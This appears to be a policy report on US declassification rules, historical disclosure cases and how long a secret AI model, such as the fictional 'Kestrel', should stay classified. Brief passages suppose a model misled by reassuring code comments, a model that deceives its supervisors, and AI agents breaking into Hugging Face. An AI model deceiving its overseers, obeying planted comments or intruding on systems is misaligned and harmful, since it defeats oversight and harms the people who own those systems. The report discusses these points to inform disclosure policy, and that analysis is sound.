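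Secrecy makes it harder to prove to a rival that American AI is not a threat. To be fully reassured, the rival would have to believe that the American models it knows about can't or won't be used to destroy it, and that the United States has no others. The first is harder to verify if the United States hides how it builds its models. Verifying the second might require inspectors to track large amounts of American computing power to rule out secret data centers.

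The paper offers three changes to special access programs, which might hold weapons designed with AI:

- The Defense Department could stop using waived status, which limits what Congress learns, for any program derived from AI. Congress could go further and forbid it by law for some weapons.
- The department could declare that it would use such weapons only in response to aggression.
- The under secretary of defense for policy, who helps oversee these programs, could take part in diplomacy with rival governments.

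The first change is probably the most convincing, because more lawmakers could object before a president used the weapon. The declaration is so easy to make that a suspicious rival could ignore it. The under secretary would know what was in the programs but could reveal little of it. None of these changes would affect covert operations by the intelligence agencies. For those, a president can limit notice to eight congressional leaders and renew that limit after 180 days, so Patell and Guest also propose tighter rules for covert action.

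They acknowledge that all three changes could backfire by suggesting that new AI weapons are being developed. They think the benefits probably outweigh this risk, because a new rule is only weak evidence that anyone has a decisive weapon.

A made-up example shows when that judgment would be wrong. Suppose a rival rates the loss from its own destruction at 100 and the loss from a preventive war, which it is sure would end the threat, at 20. It thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a secret weapon exists and a 50 percent chance that the United States would use it. Its expected loss from waiting is 15, so it waits. A new oversight rule then convinces it that the chance of a weapon is 60 percent. The rival still waits if the rule also lowers the expected chance of use to 30 percent, because its expected loss is then 18, but it attacks if the chance of use falls only to 40 percent, which raises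 the loss to 24.

Disclosing the facts can also cause alarm. In October 1961 an American official publicly described how far ahead the United States was in nuclear weapons. Some historians think this exposure of Soviet weakness contributed to Nikita Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba the next year. Openness about AI might have a similar effect. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program that plays the board game Go, was a well-publicized commercial project, yet Chinese military researchers treated it as evidence of American state power.

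Cleared reviewers and congressional committees would do little to reassure a rival, which has no reason to trust their word. The objection that secrecy alarms rivals is therefore largely an objection to hidden programs themselves, but it does not require publishing everything. A government could disclose that a program exists and the limits on its use while keeping the weapon's design secret.

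## How classification is lifted: rules and past cases

A government that wants to disclose part of a secret must first declassify that part, which means ending its classified status. Under the 2009 White House order, officials must do this as soon as the information no longer meets the conditions for classification. But few officials reread old files to check, so the order also sets deadlines and allows outsiders to request a review. The table lists the ways ordinary classified information can be declassified in the United States.

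| Route | Who decides | Who can object |
|---|---|---|
| Date or event set at the start | The official who first classifies the information | People with authorized access, who can challenge the classification |
| Automatic declassification at 25 years | Nobody, unless an agency head claims an exemption | The appeals panel can reject the exemption, and the agency head can appeal to the president |
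| Systematic review | The agency that created the records, or the Archivist for records in the National Archives | Other agencies whose secrets appear in the records |
| Mandatory review | The agency that created the information, then the appeals panel | The requester can appeal to the panel, and the agency head to the president |
| Release in the public interest | The agency head or senior official for classification | Nobody can sue under this rule |
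| Presidential decision | The president | Agencies can advise against it but not overrule it |

### Dates and events set at the start

The official who first classifies information must set a specific date or event for its declassification. An event can work better than a date. If a test report describes a flaw in a military network, for example, the official could choose the day engineers fix the flaw. If she cannot identify an earlier date or event, the information stays classified for ten years, or for up to 25 if she decides it is sensitive enough. The order allows longer periods only for information that would clearly reveal a human intelligence source or the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

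When the declassification date arrives, the information is declassified automatically. But a fact can stay classified for more than 25 years if it remains in a classification guide, because the limit for a document marked from a guide runs from that document's date. An analyst who includes the same fact in a new report 20 years later can start a new period.

An agency can also declassify information early. The official who classified it can do this, as can her successor, a supervisor, or someone with written authority from the agency. The Director of National Intelligence can declassify information about intelligence sources and methods after consulting the agency concerned. A contractor cannot declassify information, even if its own engineers produced it. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office can require an agency to declassify information if he finds that classifying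 it violated the order. The information stays classified during any appeal to the president.

### Automatic declassification at 25 years

Under the 25-year rule, records of permanent historical value lose their classified status on 31 December of the year they turn 25, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. Agency records from 2001, including many about the attacks of 11 September, therefore reach the limit on 31 December 2026.

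An agency head can exempt specific information on nine grounds. Several would suit advanced technology, because they cover information whose release would help someone build weapons of mass destruction, weaken American codes, impair the use of state-of-the-art technology in a weapon, or reveal current vulnerabilities in important systems. The agency must normally propose the exemption at least a year before the deadline, and the appeals panel can reject or shorten it. Exempted records have another deadline at 50 years. Most of those still classified at 75 years must then be declassified unless the panel approves a further extension.

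The deadline can also come later. Records filed together can wait until the newest is 25 years old, and an agency can take up to five extra years if the storage medium makes review difficult or costly. Records without permanent historical value can stay classified until the agency destroys them, so the public may never see them.

Presidents have found it hard to make automatic declassification work. According to *Security Classification Policy and Procedure* (Kosar, 2009), President Clinton's 1995 order gave agencies five years before it was to begin, and President George W. Bush later postponed the start to the end of 2006. In 2009 President Obama ordered agencies to make a backlog of 400 million pages available by the end of 2013. David concluded in *Can We Finally See Those Records?* that later orders had added new grounds for exemption and that agencies had released relatively few high-level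 records.

### Systematic review

Agencies must keep reviewing the historically valuable records they have exempted from automatic declassification. The National Declassification Center, part of the National Archives, sets priorities based on researchers' interest and the likelihood that a review will lead to release. This favors subjects historians already know about, so a forgotten technical program might wait longer even if its records contained nothing sensitive.

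If a record contains another agency's secrets, the center refers it to that agency. If the agency does not answer within a year, it loses its claim to keep its part of the record secret. This is one of the few places in the order where an agency's delay leads to disclosure.

### Mandatory review and the appeals panel

A member of the public can request a "mandatory" review, which obliges the agency to examine a record but not to release it. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) describes this route as open to American citizens, permanent residents and organizations. The requester must describe the document well enough for the agency to find it with reasonable effort. This is a serious obstacle for someone interested in an unacknowledged program, because it is hard to describe a document without any reason to believe it exists.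 An agency can also decline to repeat a review it carried out within the past two years.

A requester who is refused can appeal within the agency and then to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Its members are senior officials representing the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the president's National Security Advisor. The CIA can add a voting member when its information is at issue. A requester can also go straight to the panel if an agency has not answered the original request within a year.

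The panel can overrule an agency, but appeals routinely take more than a decade, according to LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024). Three researchers had filed more than two-thirds of the pending appeals. The panel was still waiting for agencies to send the records for 400 cases. Journalists and others who need an answer quickly mostly don't appeal.

The 2009 order directs agencies to consider the panel's decisions when they review other records, but LLRX found that agencies do not adopt them as guidance. The panel publishes no substantive explanation of its reasoning, so its decisions are hard to apply to other records. If it released a 1970s report on radar, another agency could keep withholding a similar report, and a researcher who wanted that one would have to start the process from the beginning.

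A Freedom of Information Act request can lead to a similar review. If the agency refuses the request, the requester can sue, and the court can decide whether the agency properly classified the information. But judges usually give considerable weight to officials' predictions about harm, so a lawsuit is not necessarily the better choice. Someone who wants the panel to consider a record also cannot litigate the same issue at the same time.

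Declassified information does not always become public, because agencies can withhold it on other legal grounds, such as privacy or export controls. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* describes a proposal to let the defense secretary withhold "controlled unclassified information", a broad category of sensitive but unclassified records. If Congress agreed, a researcher could win a declassification appeal and still not receive the document.

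### The public interest and the president

Officials can release information that still meets the conditions for classification. The 2009 order presumes that such information needs protection, but allows for exceptional cases when the public interest in disclosure outweighs the expected damage. The agency head or senior official for classification has discretion to decide. She might, for example, disclose a secret finding about an unsafe aircraft so that other countries' pilots would stop flying it.

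The Senate and House intelligence committees can vote to disclose classified information they hold, and the president has five days to object. If he objects, the full chamber can decide whether to release it. In 2018 the House committee voted to release a memorandum about FBI surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser, and President Trump declassified it. Congress can also pass a law requiring a declassification review, as it did for records about the September 11 attacks.

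The Public Interest Declassification Board advises the president on such requests. The president appoints five of its nine members, and congressional leaders appoint the other four. In its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the board recommended giving priority to 17 interview transcripts from the September 11 commission and the commission's 7,000-word summary of intelligence the president had received before the attacks. The commission had wanted these records released, but the board has no power to release them.

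The president can declassify any executive branch document, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that even the president must follow established procedures. The court rejected a newspaper's argument that President Trump had declassified a program of payments to Syrian rebels by writing on Twitter in 2017 about ending them. Lawyers still dispute how much the ruling limits a president, who can rewrite those procedures.

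### Why a leak does not declassify

Leaked information stays classified because otherwise anyone who broke the rules could declassify it, which only a few officials are allowed to do. A leak also leaves a foreign government unsure whether the information is accurate or complete, and official confirmation would remove that doubt.

This reasoning weakens as the information spreads. Once engineers around the world have reproduced a leaked design, keeping it classified mainly prevents people with clearances from discussing it. An official can take the leak into account and declassify the design because disclosure would no longer do identifiable damage, but the design stays classified until she does.

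Taking back an official release is even harder. The agency head must personally approve the reclassification in writing, and the agency must be able to recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. The agency might manage this with one paper file that few people had read, but it could hardly do so with a file that thousands had downloaded.

### Nuclear information

The 25-year rule does not apply to Restricted Data, the nuclear information covered by the Atomic Energy Act. The Energy Department declassifies such information when it decides that publication would create no undue risk to the country's defense and security. If the information mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons, the Defense Department must agree, and the president settles any dispute.

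The two departments can also move such information into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name. The change lets the military handle the information much like other secrets, but the 25-year rule still does not apply. Information about where the United States once stored nuclear weapons can therefore remain secret long after the weapons were removed.

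Nuclear secrets can delay the release of other records. In 1998 Congress required agencies to check old records page by page for nuclear information unless the records were highly unlikely to contain any. A single memorandum that mentions a warhead might therefore delay the release of a whole box of diplomatic papers.

### Loosening or closing a special access program

Officials can relax a special access program (SAP) without declassifying anything in it. They can acknowledge that it exists, end its waiver from normal reporting to Congress, or admit more people. They can also move information out of the program and into the ordinary Secret or Top Secret system, where anyone with the right clearance and a need to know could have access, subject to any other controls. For example, a military planner might then learn about a weapon that is still secret from the public.

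The annual review of each SAP is the obvious time to consider these changes. At the Defense Department, officials can then check a newer program against the termination criteria in its original plan.

The end of a program is poor evidence that its contents will soon become public. When officials close a program, its files keep their classification levels and dates. Its former staff must still keep its secrets, even if the project failed and the department never built anything. Someone who wants to write about the program must wait until the particular information she needs is declassified through one of the available routes.

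### The Smyth Report and the Tolman committee, 1945 to 1946

On 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American government published an account of how it had built the atomic bomb. Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist, had written it at the request of General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. They wanted to give citizens enough information to discuss atomic policy and to show scientists what they were allowed to discuss.

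The report described much of the physics and the general methods of producing the bomb's materials. It left out the bomb's design and most of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering that another country would have needed. Groves warned in the foreword that anyone who disclosed more without permission could face severe penalties.

One rule for the report allowed Smyth to include information that had no real bearing on bomb production, or that a group of 15 competent scientists could find in a good college laboratory within a year. Basing the rule partly on how hard a fact would be to rediscover made it more precise than a general test of sensitivity, although somebody still had to guess what the 15 scientists could do.

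The report also showed how editing can draw attention to a secret. The first version mentioned that products of the nuclear reaction could "poison" a reactor, but the later Princeton edition omitted this. The Soviet translation included the passage, so its editors had evidently compared the two versions.

In November 1945 Groves asked seven senior scientists, led by the physicist Richard Tolman, how to release more of the project's information. They sorted it by subject into what the government could publish and what it should keep secret for the time being. They favored releasing basic science and medical research, and keeping weapon design and important production methods secret. They doubted that hiding basic science would make the country safer in the long run. In 1946 officials used their recommendations to write a guide that reviewers could apply to individual papers.

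This worked better than asking whether the whole Manhattan Project should stay secret. A chemist could publish a paper on a radioactive element even if the same laboratory was still working on bombs. But the guide could not prevent later delays. The project's 36-volume internal history became public only about 70 years after the war. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Garwin on Strategic Security Challenges to the US* (2017), reviewers went through it line by line, and the CIA still withheld a few passages.

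### The F-117, 1988

The F-117 was an attack aircraft that Lockheed designed to be very hard to detect on radar. It first flew in 1981 and entered service in 1983 at a remote base in Nevada, where pilots normally flew it only at night to hide it. The Defense Department acknowledged the aircraft on 10 November 1988, releasing some basic facts and one grainy photograph taken from an angle that made the shape hard to judge.

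The department announced the aircraft mainly because the Air Force wanted to fly it in daylight and train with other units, which it could hardly do while denying that the aircraft existed. Constant night flying also tired the pilots, two of whom had died in crashes in 1986 and 1987. The department withheld details of the aircraft's performance and of the technology that reduced its radar signature.

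Outsiders had suspected for years that a stealth aircraft existed, and in 1986 a toy company had sold a popular model of one, with the wrong shape. Official confirmation gave foreign governments some information but did not reveal how to build or detect the aircraft. The Air Force showed it to the public in 1990 and used it heavily in the 1991 Gulf War, while much of its technology stayed secret. In 1999 Serbian forces shot one down, and others could then study materials in the wreckage that the United States had not released.

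### The CORONA satellites, 1995

CORONA was the first American program to photograph other countries from space. Its satellites dropped capsules of film that aircraft caught in midair. The program returned its first pictures in 1960 and ended in 1972. The government described the early launches as scientific missions called Discoverer.

In February 1995 President Clinton ordered the release of more than 800,000 images from CORONA and two related programs. The cameras were obsolete, and the pictures had become valuable to people outside intelligence. Scientists have since used the images to study shrinking glaciers, and archaeologists have used them to find ancient roads and settlements that building or farming later destroyed.

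The order did not cover newer satellites or some older ones with sharper cameras, but it required officials to review other obsolete systems over the following years. They released images from one of these, KH-7, in 2002, and disclosed much more about the GAMBIT and HEXAGON programs in 2011. The government could therefore give scientists a large historical collection without revealing how much detail its current satellites could capture.

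The decision came more than 20 years after CORONA's last flight. The wait made release fairly safe but delayed the benefits, since a researcher studying a glacier in 1980 could have used the images just as well. The government might have released selected pictures earlier, perhaps at lower quality, although even those would have confirmed which places it was watching.

### The revision of space secrecy, 2024

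In January 2024 the Defense Department announced that Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks had approved a new classification policy for space programs. John Plumb, then the department's senior official for space policy, said it replaced rules that were about 20 years old and no longer suited current conditions. The department wanted to move some information out of SAPs so that more of the armed forces, allies and companies could use it.

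The policy loosened access to information but did not release it to the public. With fewer facts held in SAPs, a satellite operator could prepare for an attack with an ally, instead of discovering during a crisis that the ally was not allowed to know about the defense. The policy is classified, so outsiders do not know exactly which restrictions it removed.

The results are hard to measure. The department's 2024 rules for SAPs encouraged wider sharing, and American commanders have worked more openly with allies in space. In September 2025, for example, the United States and Britain announced that an American satellite had moved to inspect a British one in their first coordinated maneuver of this kind. But cooperation was growing anyway, and the department has published no count of the programs it has opened or moved. A change in policy also does little until officials rewrite the guides that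 engineers and planners use every day.

### The backlog and the AI pilot

The Defense Department still has a lot of older material to review. An Air Force notice from August 2026 put its backlog at about 140 million paper pages. One person reviewing 30 pages an hour for 1,600 hours a year would need about 2,900 years to finish, not counting the time needed to resolve disagreements between agencies.

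The AI pilot that Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered on 5 October 2026 uses the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), which the Air Force developed. The department has 180 days, until 3 April 2027, to begin a limited deployment. The Air Force secretary runs the pilot, and the under secretary for intelligence and security oversees it, according to ExecutiveGov. In late November, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported that officials wanted to make the department's growing volume of classified material easier to manage.

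If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all of the department's original classification decisions. It is unclear from this phrase how much the software will decide. It may only record officials' choices and help other people find them. The department has historically reserved these decisions for designated officials (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). The 2009 order still requires this, so software could recommend an original classification but could not lawfully make one by itself.

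Other agencies are testing similar tools. In July 2025 the CIA showed the Public Interest Declassification Board several tools it uses to speed up parts of its review. A university-affiliated research laboratory was also testing AI models on real data to find out which could help with declassification. The board's report gives no error rates for any of these tools.

Even a low error rate could matter at this scale. Suppose 5 percent of the 140 million pages still need protection. If software missed only 1 percent of those, it would clear 70,000 pages of secrets for release without any reviewer seeing them. If it also wrongly flagged 10 percent of the harmless pages, people would have to check about 20 million pages in all. At the same reading speed, that would take about 420 years of work, which is still far less than reading every page.

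Human reviewers also miss secrets, so the software's misses should be compared with theirs. Software may repeat the same mistake in every similar document, while different reviewers are more likely to make different mistakes. A good pilot would give the software and the reviewers the same sample of documents and have experts examine the disagreements. It would also check a random selection of the pages the software marked for release, because checking only the pages it flagged as sensitive would miss the most damaging errors.

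Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a research institute, told Lawrence that automation could reduce labeling mistakes and help information reach the people who need it. He also warned that it could spread errors faster, and that an adversary might combine harmless-looking releases to work out something secret. A page-by-page test would miss such combinations. To catch them, software would have to compare each page with everything already public. An adversary could also use AI to search the same releases for connections.

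Wallin questioned whether the pilot was long enough. The department did not immediately answer questions about which AI models it would use or whether it had concerns about using them on sensitive information. The models' security matters as well as their accuracy, because a system that records every original decision would give a spy a list of what the department most wants to hide.

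## Deciding when a secret AI model can be released

An official who classifies something for the default ten years assumes it will stay sensitive for about that long. This may be reasonable for a submarine, which can serve for decades, but an AI model can lose its lead within months. The official can instead set an earlier date or event for declassification, but to choose it well she needs to know how quickly others are catching up, what they would gain from the model's release, and which parts of it are still worth hiding.

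### How quickly others catch up

One way to estimate how long a model's secrecy will be useful is to measure how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, secrecy no longer keeps those abilities from people with computers that can run it.

Epoch AI, a research institute, calculated how far the best open-weight model lagged behind the leading model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, compared with three months in an earlier estimate covering January 2023 to October 2025. It rose to six months when the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the earlier leading model.

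Britain's AI Security Institute tested cyber skills separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. Open-weight models from most of 2025 had trailed the frontier by six to ten months.

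The American testing center also assessed GLM-5.2 and published its results on 17 July, although it had reportedly been told in June to stop publishing assessments. CAISI (2026) found the model similar overall to one from December 2025, and similar in cyber capabilities to one from February 2026.

Two later estimates cover newer models. Barry measured GLM-5.3 for Epoch AI in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka (2026) compared general scores on 3 December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* and found that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had matched a level that a closed model reached 93 days earlier.

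| Estimate | What it measures | Lag | Number of such lags in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | 30, or 20 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months | 17 to 30 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General capability and cyber skills | About 6 and 4 months | 20 and 30 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months | 17 to 20 |
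| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | 93 days | 39 |

The cyber estimates use different tests, so they don't show that the gap widened between July and October. But all of these lags are much shorter than the default classification period of ten years. If an official had classified the best language model of December 2016 for that period, it would remain classified until December 2026, even though it predates the publication of the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

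### What the lag leaves out

A short lag in general capability does not show that anyone has rediscovered a particular dangerous method. Kimi K3, an earlier model from the developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind on general scores when its weights came out, by Raschka's count. But in a joint examination by the British and American testing centers, it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at attacking software, The Decoder reported. It failed the hardest levels of a test that uses 41 flaws from the Chrome browser. If officials had relied on the general lag and released a secret model for writing such attacks after three months, they would have given the public an ability that no open-weight model yet had.

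The lag can also change suddenly. Some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has observed came in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI cautioned that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. A single method can stay secret for much longer, as IBM's method of attacking ciphers did for about 16 years.

Epoch AI says its estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and leading companies do not always release their best models. A secret model might also be harder to match because nobody outside can train an imitation on its answers. However, a hostile state with an unreleased model of its own does not have to wait for an open-weight one. Secrecy may therefore protect against criminals for a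 year but against a foreign intelligence service for only a few weeks.

For these reasons, the lag is a better guide to how often officials should review a secret than to when they should release it. A review every three or four months would suit a model much better than the annual review that special access programs require.

### Why waiting has value and what it costs

Officials cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. AISI points out that the developer then permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban some of them, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Officials who are unsure how dangerous a model is therefore have a good reason to wait, since they can still publish the weights later.

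Delaying a model's release helps only if something useful happens in the meantime. Testers might discover what the model can do, software companies might fix the flaws it finds in their products, or another developer might publish something just as capable. If nobody tests the model, officials will know no more about its dangers after a year of waiting.

Meanwhile, the harm from secrecy adds up. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, safeguards stopped leading American models from helping the company investigate. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If Z.ai had kept that model secret, the investigation would probably have taken longer.

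Secrecy can also cause alarm about discoveries that turn out to be harmless. For weeks before Anthropic published its papers on post-quantum encryption, people speculated that the result could break internet security. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws* quotes Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne, who saw "little reason to keep it secret for so long". This is easier to say in hindsight, because Anthropic first had to find out whether the attack worked on real systems. But once it knew, further delay mainly let the rumors continue.

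### Comparing the harm with the cost

Releasing a secret model adds harm only if it lets people do something they could not already do with other models. Price also matters, because an attacker may prefer an old, cheap model to a slightly better one. AISI estimated that, on tasks both models solved reliably, GLM-5.2 cost about $6 per task, compared with $15 for the closed model it matched.

Let *D(t)* be the harm that a public model would add in month *t*, given what others already have, and let *C* be the monthly cost of keeping it secret. Releasing the model in month *t* instead of a month later adds *D(t)* in harm and saves *C*. If the added harm falls steadily as others catch up, officials should release the model in the first month when *D(t)* is less than *C*.

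The total harm that release might ever cause has to be compared with the total losses from keeping the model secret. If it is compared with only one month of those losses, the harm will nearly always look larger, so the model would stay secret indefinitely.

Suppose a secret model is very good at finding flaws in software. The numbers in this example are invented. If officials published the model today, criminals would use it to cause an extra $100 million of damage a month. This figure halves every four months as other models improve and companies repair their software. Secrecy costs $20 million a month because hospitals and businesses cannot use the model to find flaws in their own software.

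| Month | Added harm in that month if the model is public | Cost of one more month of secrecy | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $20 million | Wait |
| 4 | $50 million | $20 million | Wait |
| 8 | $25 million | $20 million | Wait |
| 10 | $18 million | $20 million | Release |
| 12 | $12.5 million | $20 million | Release |

Delaying release until month 10 costs $200 million and prevents about $517 million of damage. Extending the delay to the ten-year default costs another $2.2 billion but prevents only about $111 million more.

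Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the model contains a method nobody else will find soon, in which case releasing it would add $100 million of harm a month for two more years. A three-month test could settle the question, and the delay would cost at most $60 million. Without the test, officials would run a 10 percent risk of losing $80 million a month (the harm minus the $20 million monthly cost of secrecy) for 24 months, an expected loss of $192 million. They should therefore test the model before releasing it.

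Officials cannot estimate these amounts precisely, but they can see which estimates matter most. If secrecy cost only $10 million a month, the release date in the basic example would move from month 10 to month 14. If the harm halved every 12 months instead of every four, the date would move to month 28. In this example, measuring how fast others are catching up matters more than finding the exact cost of secrecy.

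The rule can also support keeping a model secret for a very long time. If a model could help someone make a deadly virus, the added harm from releasing it might hardly fall over time, because hospitals can't repair the human body the way a company repairs software.

### A sample classification guide

A security classification guide can set a different declassification event for each part of a model, much as the Tolman committee sorted the Manhattan Project's information by subject. A single declassification date for the whole model would keep its least sensitive parts secret for as long as its most sensitive one.

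The guide below is for Kestrel, a fictional model that the Defense Department commissioned to find software flaws. One military unit uses it. A contractor trained it only on public code, so its weights contain no information that was already classified.

| Part | Level | Event that ends secrecy | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Secret | The department offers Kestrel to other units or to companies | 1 year |
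| Test scores | Secret | A model on public sale scores as high on a comparable test | 2 years |
| Safety failures | Secret | A fix reaches users, or 90 days pass after a warning to other developers | 6 months |
| Training methods | Top Secret | Researchers outside the program publish essentially the same method | 3 years |
| Weights | Top Secret | An open-weight model matches Kestrel on each of its most dangerous tasks | 5 years |
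| Users | Secret | The unit stops using Kestrel and finishes the operations it supported | 10 years |

Somebody has to watch for these events, so the guide should name an office to check every three months whether the best open-weight models have matched Kestrel. The events also have to be specific, because one like "when the weights are no longer sensitive" would leave the official with the same decision she had at the start.

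The latest dates ensure that nothing stays secret just because its event never happens. If the weights were still dangerous after five years, an official could decide to keep them secret longer, but she would have to record that decision.

The condition for releasing the weights refers to particular tasks because a general score could be misleading. If an open-weight model matched Kestrel at finding flaws but not at turning them into attacks, Kestrel's weights would stay secret. The users' identities have the longest limit because a rival laboratory can rediscover a training method, but its progress doesn't make it safer to reveal which unit attacked a foreign network.

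### Why safety failures could come first

A safety failure in a secret model often matters to people who have never heard of the model. Suppose Kestrel overlooks flaws in any code file with a comment saying that an expert has checked it. Commercial models with similar training might make the same mistake, and banks may be relying on them. The fix could be as simple as deleting the comments before a model reads the file, which a bank's engineers could do the day they learned of the problem.

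Kestrel's operators could publish a warning that models trained to find flaws sometimes trust comments they should ignore. The warning would not need to reveal that Kestrel exists, and it would give a rival little help in building its own model. An early deadline would also make it harder for officials to use security as an excuse to hide an embarrassing failure.

The main objection is that attackers can use the warning too. An enemy who read it could add reassuring comments to software they wanted to sabotage. Even a description of the fix can be dangerous. According to an October 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

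This is a good reason to wait until a fix reaches users, and to tell other developers privately before telling the public. It is a weaker reason to wait indefinitely, because attackers can discover the failure themselves. Some failures also have no quick fix. If Kestrel sometimes deceived the people supervising it, engineers might need years to understand why. Under the 90-day limit, the program would disclose the failure but withhold the exact instructions that trigger it, so outsiders could take precautions such as checking a model's work by other means.

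### Releasing a model in stages

Officials can release a model in stages instead of either keeping it in a secure room or giving everyone its weights. They give more people access over time and use each group's experience to help decide about the next.

This idea was already part of the American debate in 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, examined whether to restrict powerful open-weight models. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a chapter of its report, compares restricting weights with monitoring the risks and with accepting or promoting openness. Restrictions could keep some dangerous abilities from criminals and hostile states, but they would also hinder safety research and might drive talent abroad. Monitoring would let the government target its response, but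 it would require a large investment in staff and testing. The agency recommended monitoring rather than immediate restrictions.

The NTIA warned that American restrictions would not remove the risks if other countries capable of building such models did not adopt them too. That warning has since become more important, because Chinese developers now lead in open-weight models. By Raschka's measure, the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models on 3 December, nearly twice the lag of China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. An official deciding whether to release a secret American model therefore has to consider what foreign developers have published, as well as what American law allows.

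Plans for staged release differ mainly in what has to happen before the next stage. In a comment the NTIA quoted, Anthony Barrett wanted developers to begin with secured access and withhold the weights until enough time had passed without substantial harm. In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would withhold the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. During that time, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments. OpenAI and Anthropic set no date for their strongest hacking models and require organizations to register, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

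Z.ai's two weeks probably gave defenders too little time to do much. The company claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and software maintainers could hardly have fixed them all in that time. Z.ai wrote on its page for *GLM-5.3* that the model's cyber abilities had developed faster than it expected, which is a reason for more testing. Axios reported that the company acknowledged it could not control what people did with the weights afterwards.

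It is hard to tell how much harm the release of GLM-5.3 did. In October, a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures led Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, to reconsider his earlier view. But closed models find flaws too, and a disclosure often means that a defender found the flaw first, so the number of disclosures is poor evidence of the release's effects.

Barrett's condition is better than a fixed date because it depends on what happens, but somebody still has to decide what counts as substantial harm and how long is enough. For Kestrel, cleared testers could use the model first, then companies that maintain important software, then the public through a monitored website. The department could close any stage if something went wrong.

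Publishing the weights is the last stage of release and the only irreversible one. The model's good behavior on the website would be weak evidence that publication was safe, because website users would face safeguards and monitoring that anyone with the weights could remove or avoid. Testers should therefore remove the safeguards themselves before publication and measure what the model adds to the open-weight models already available.
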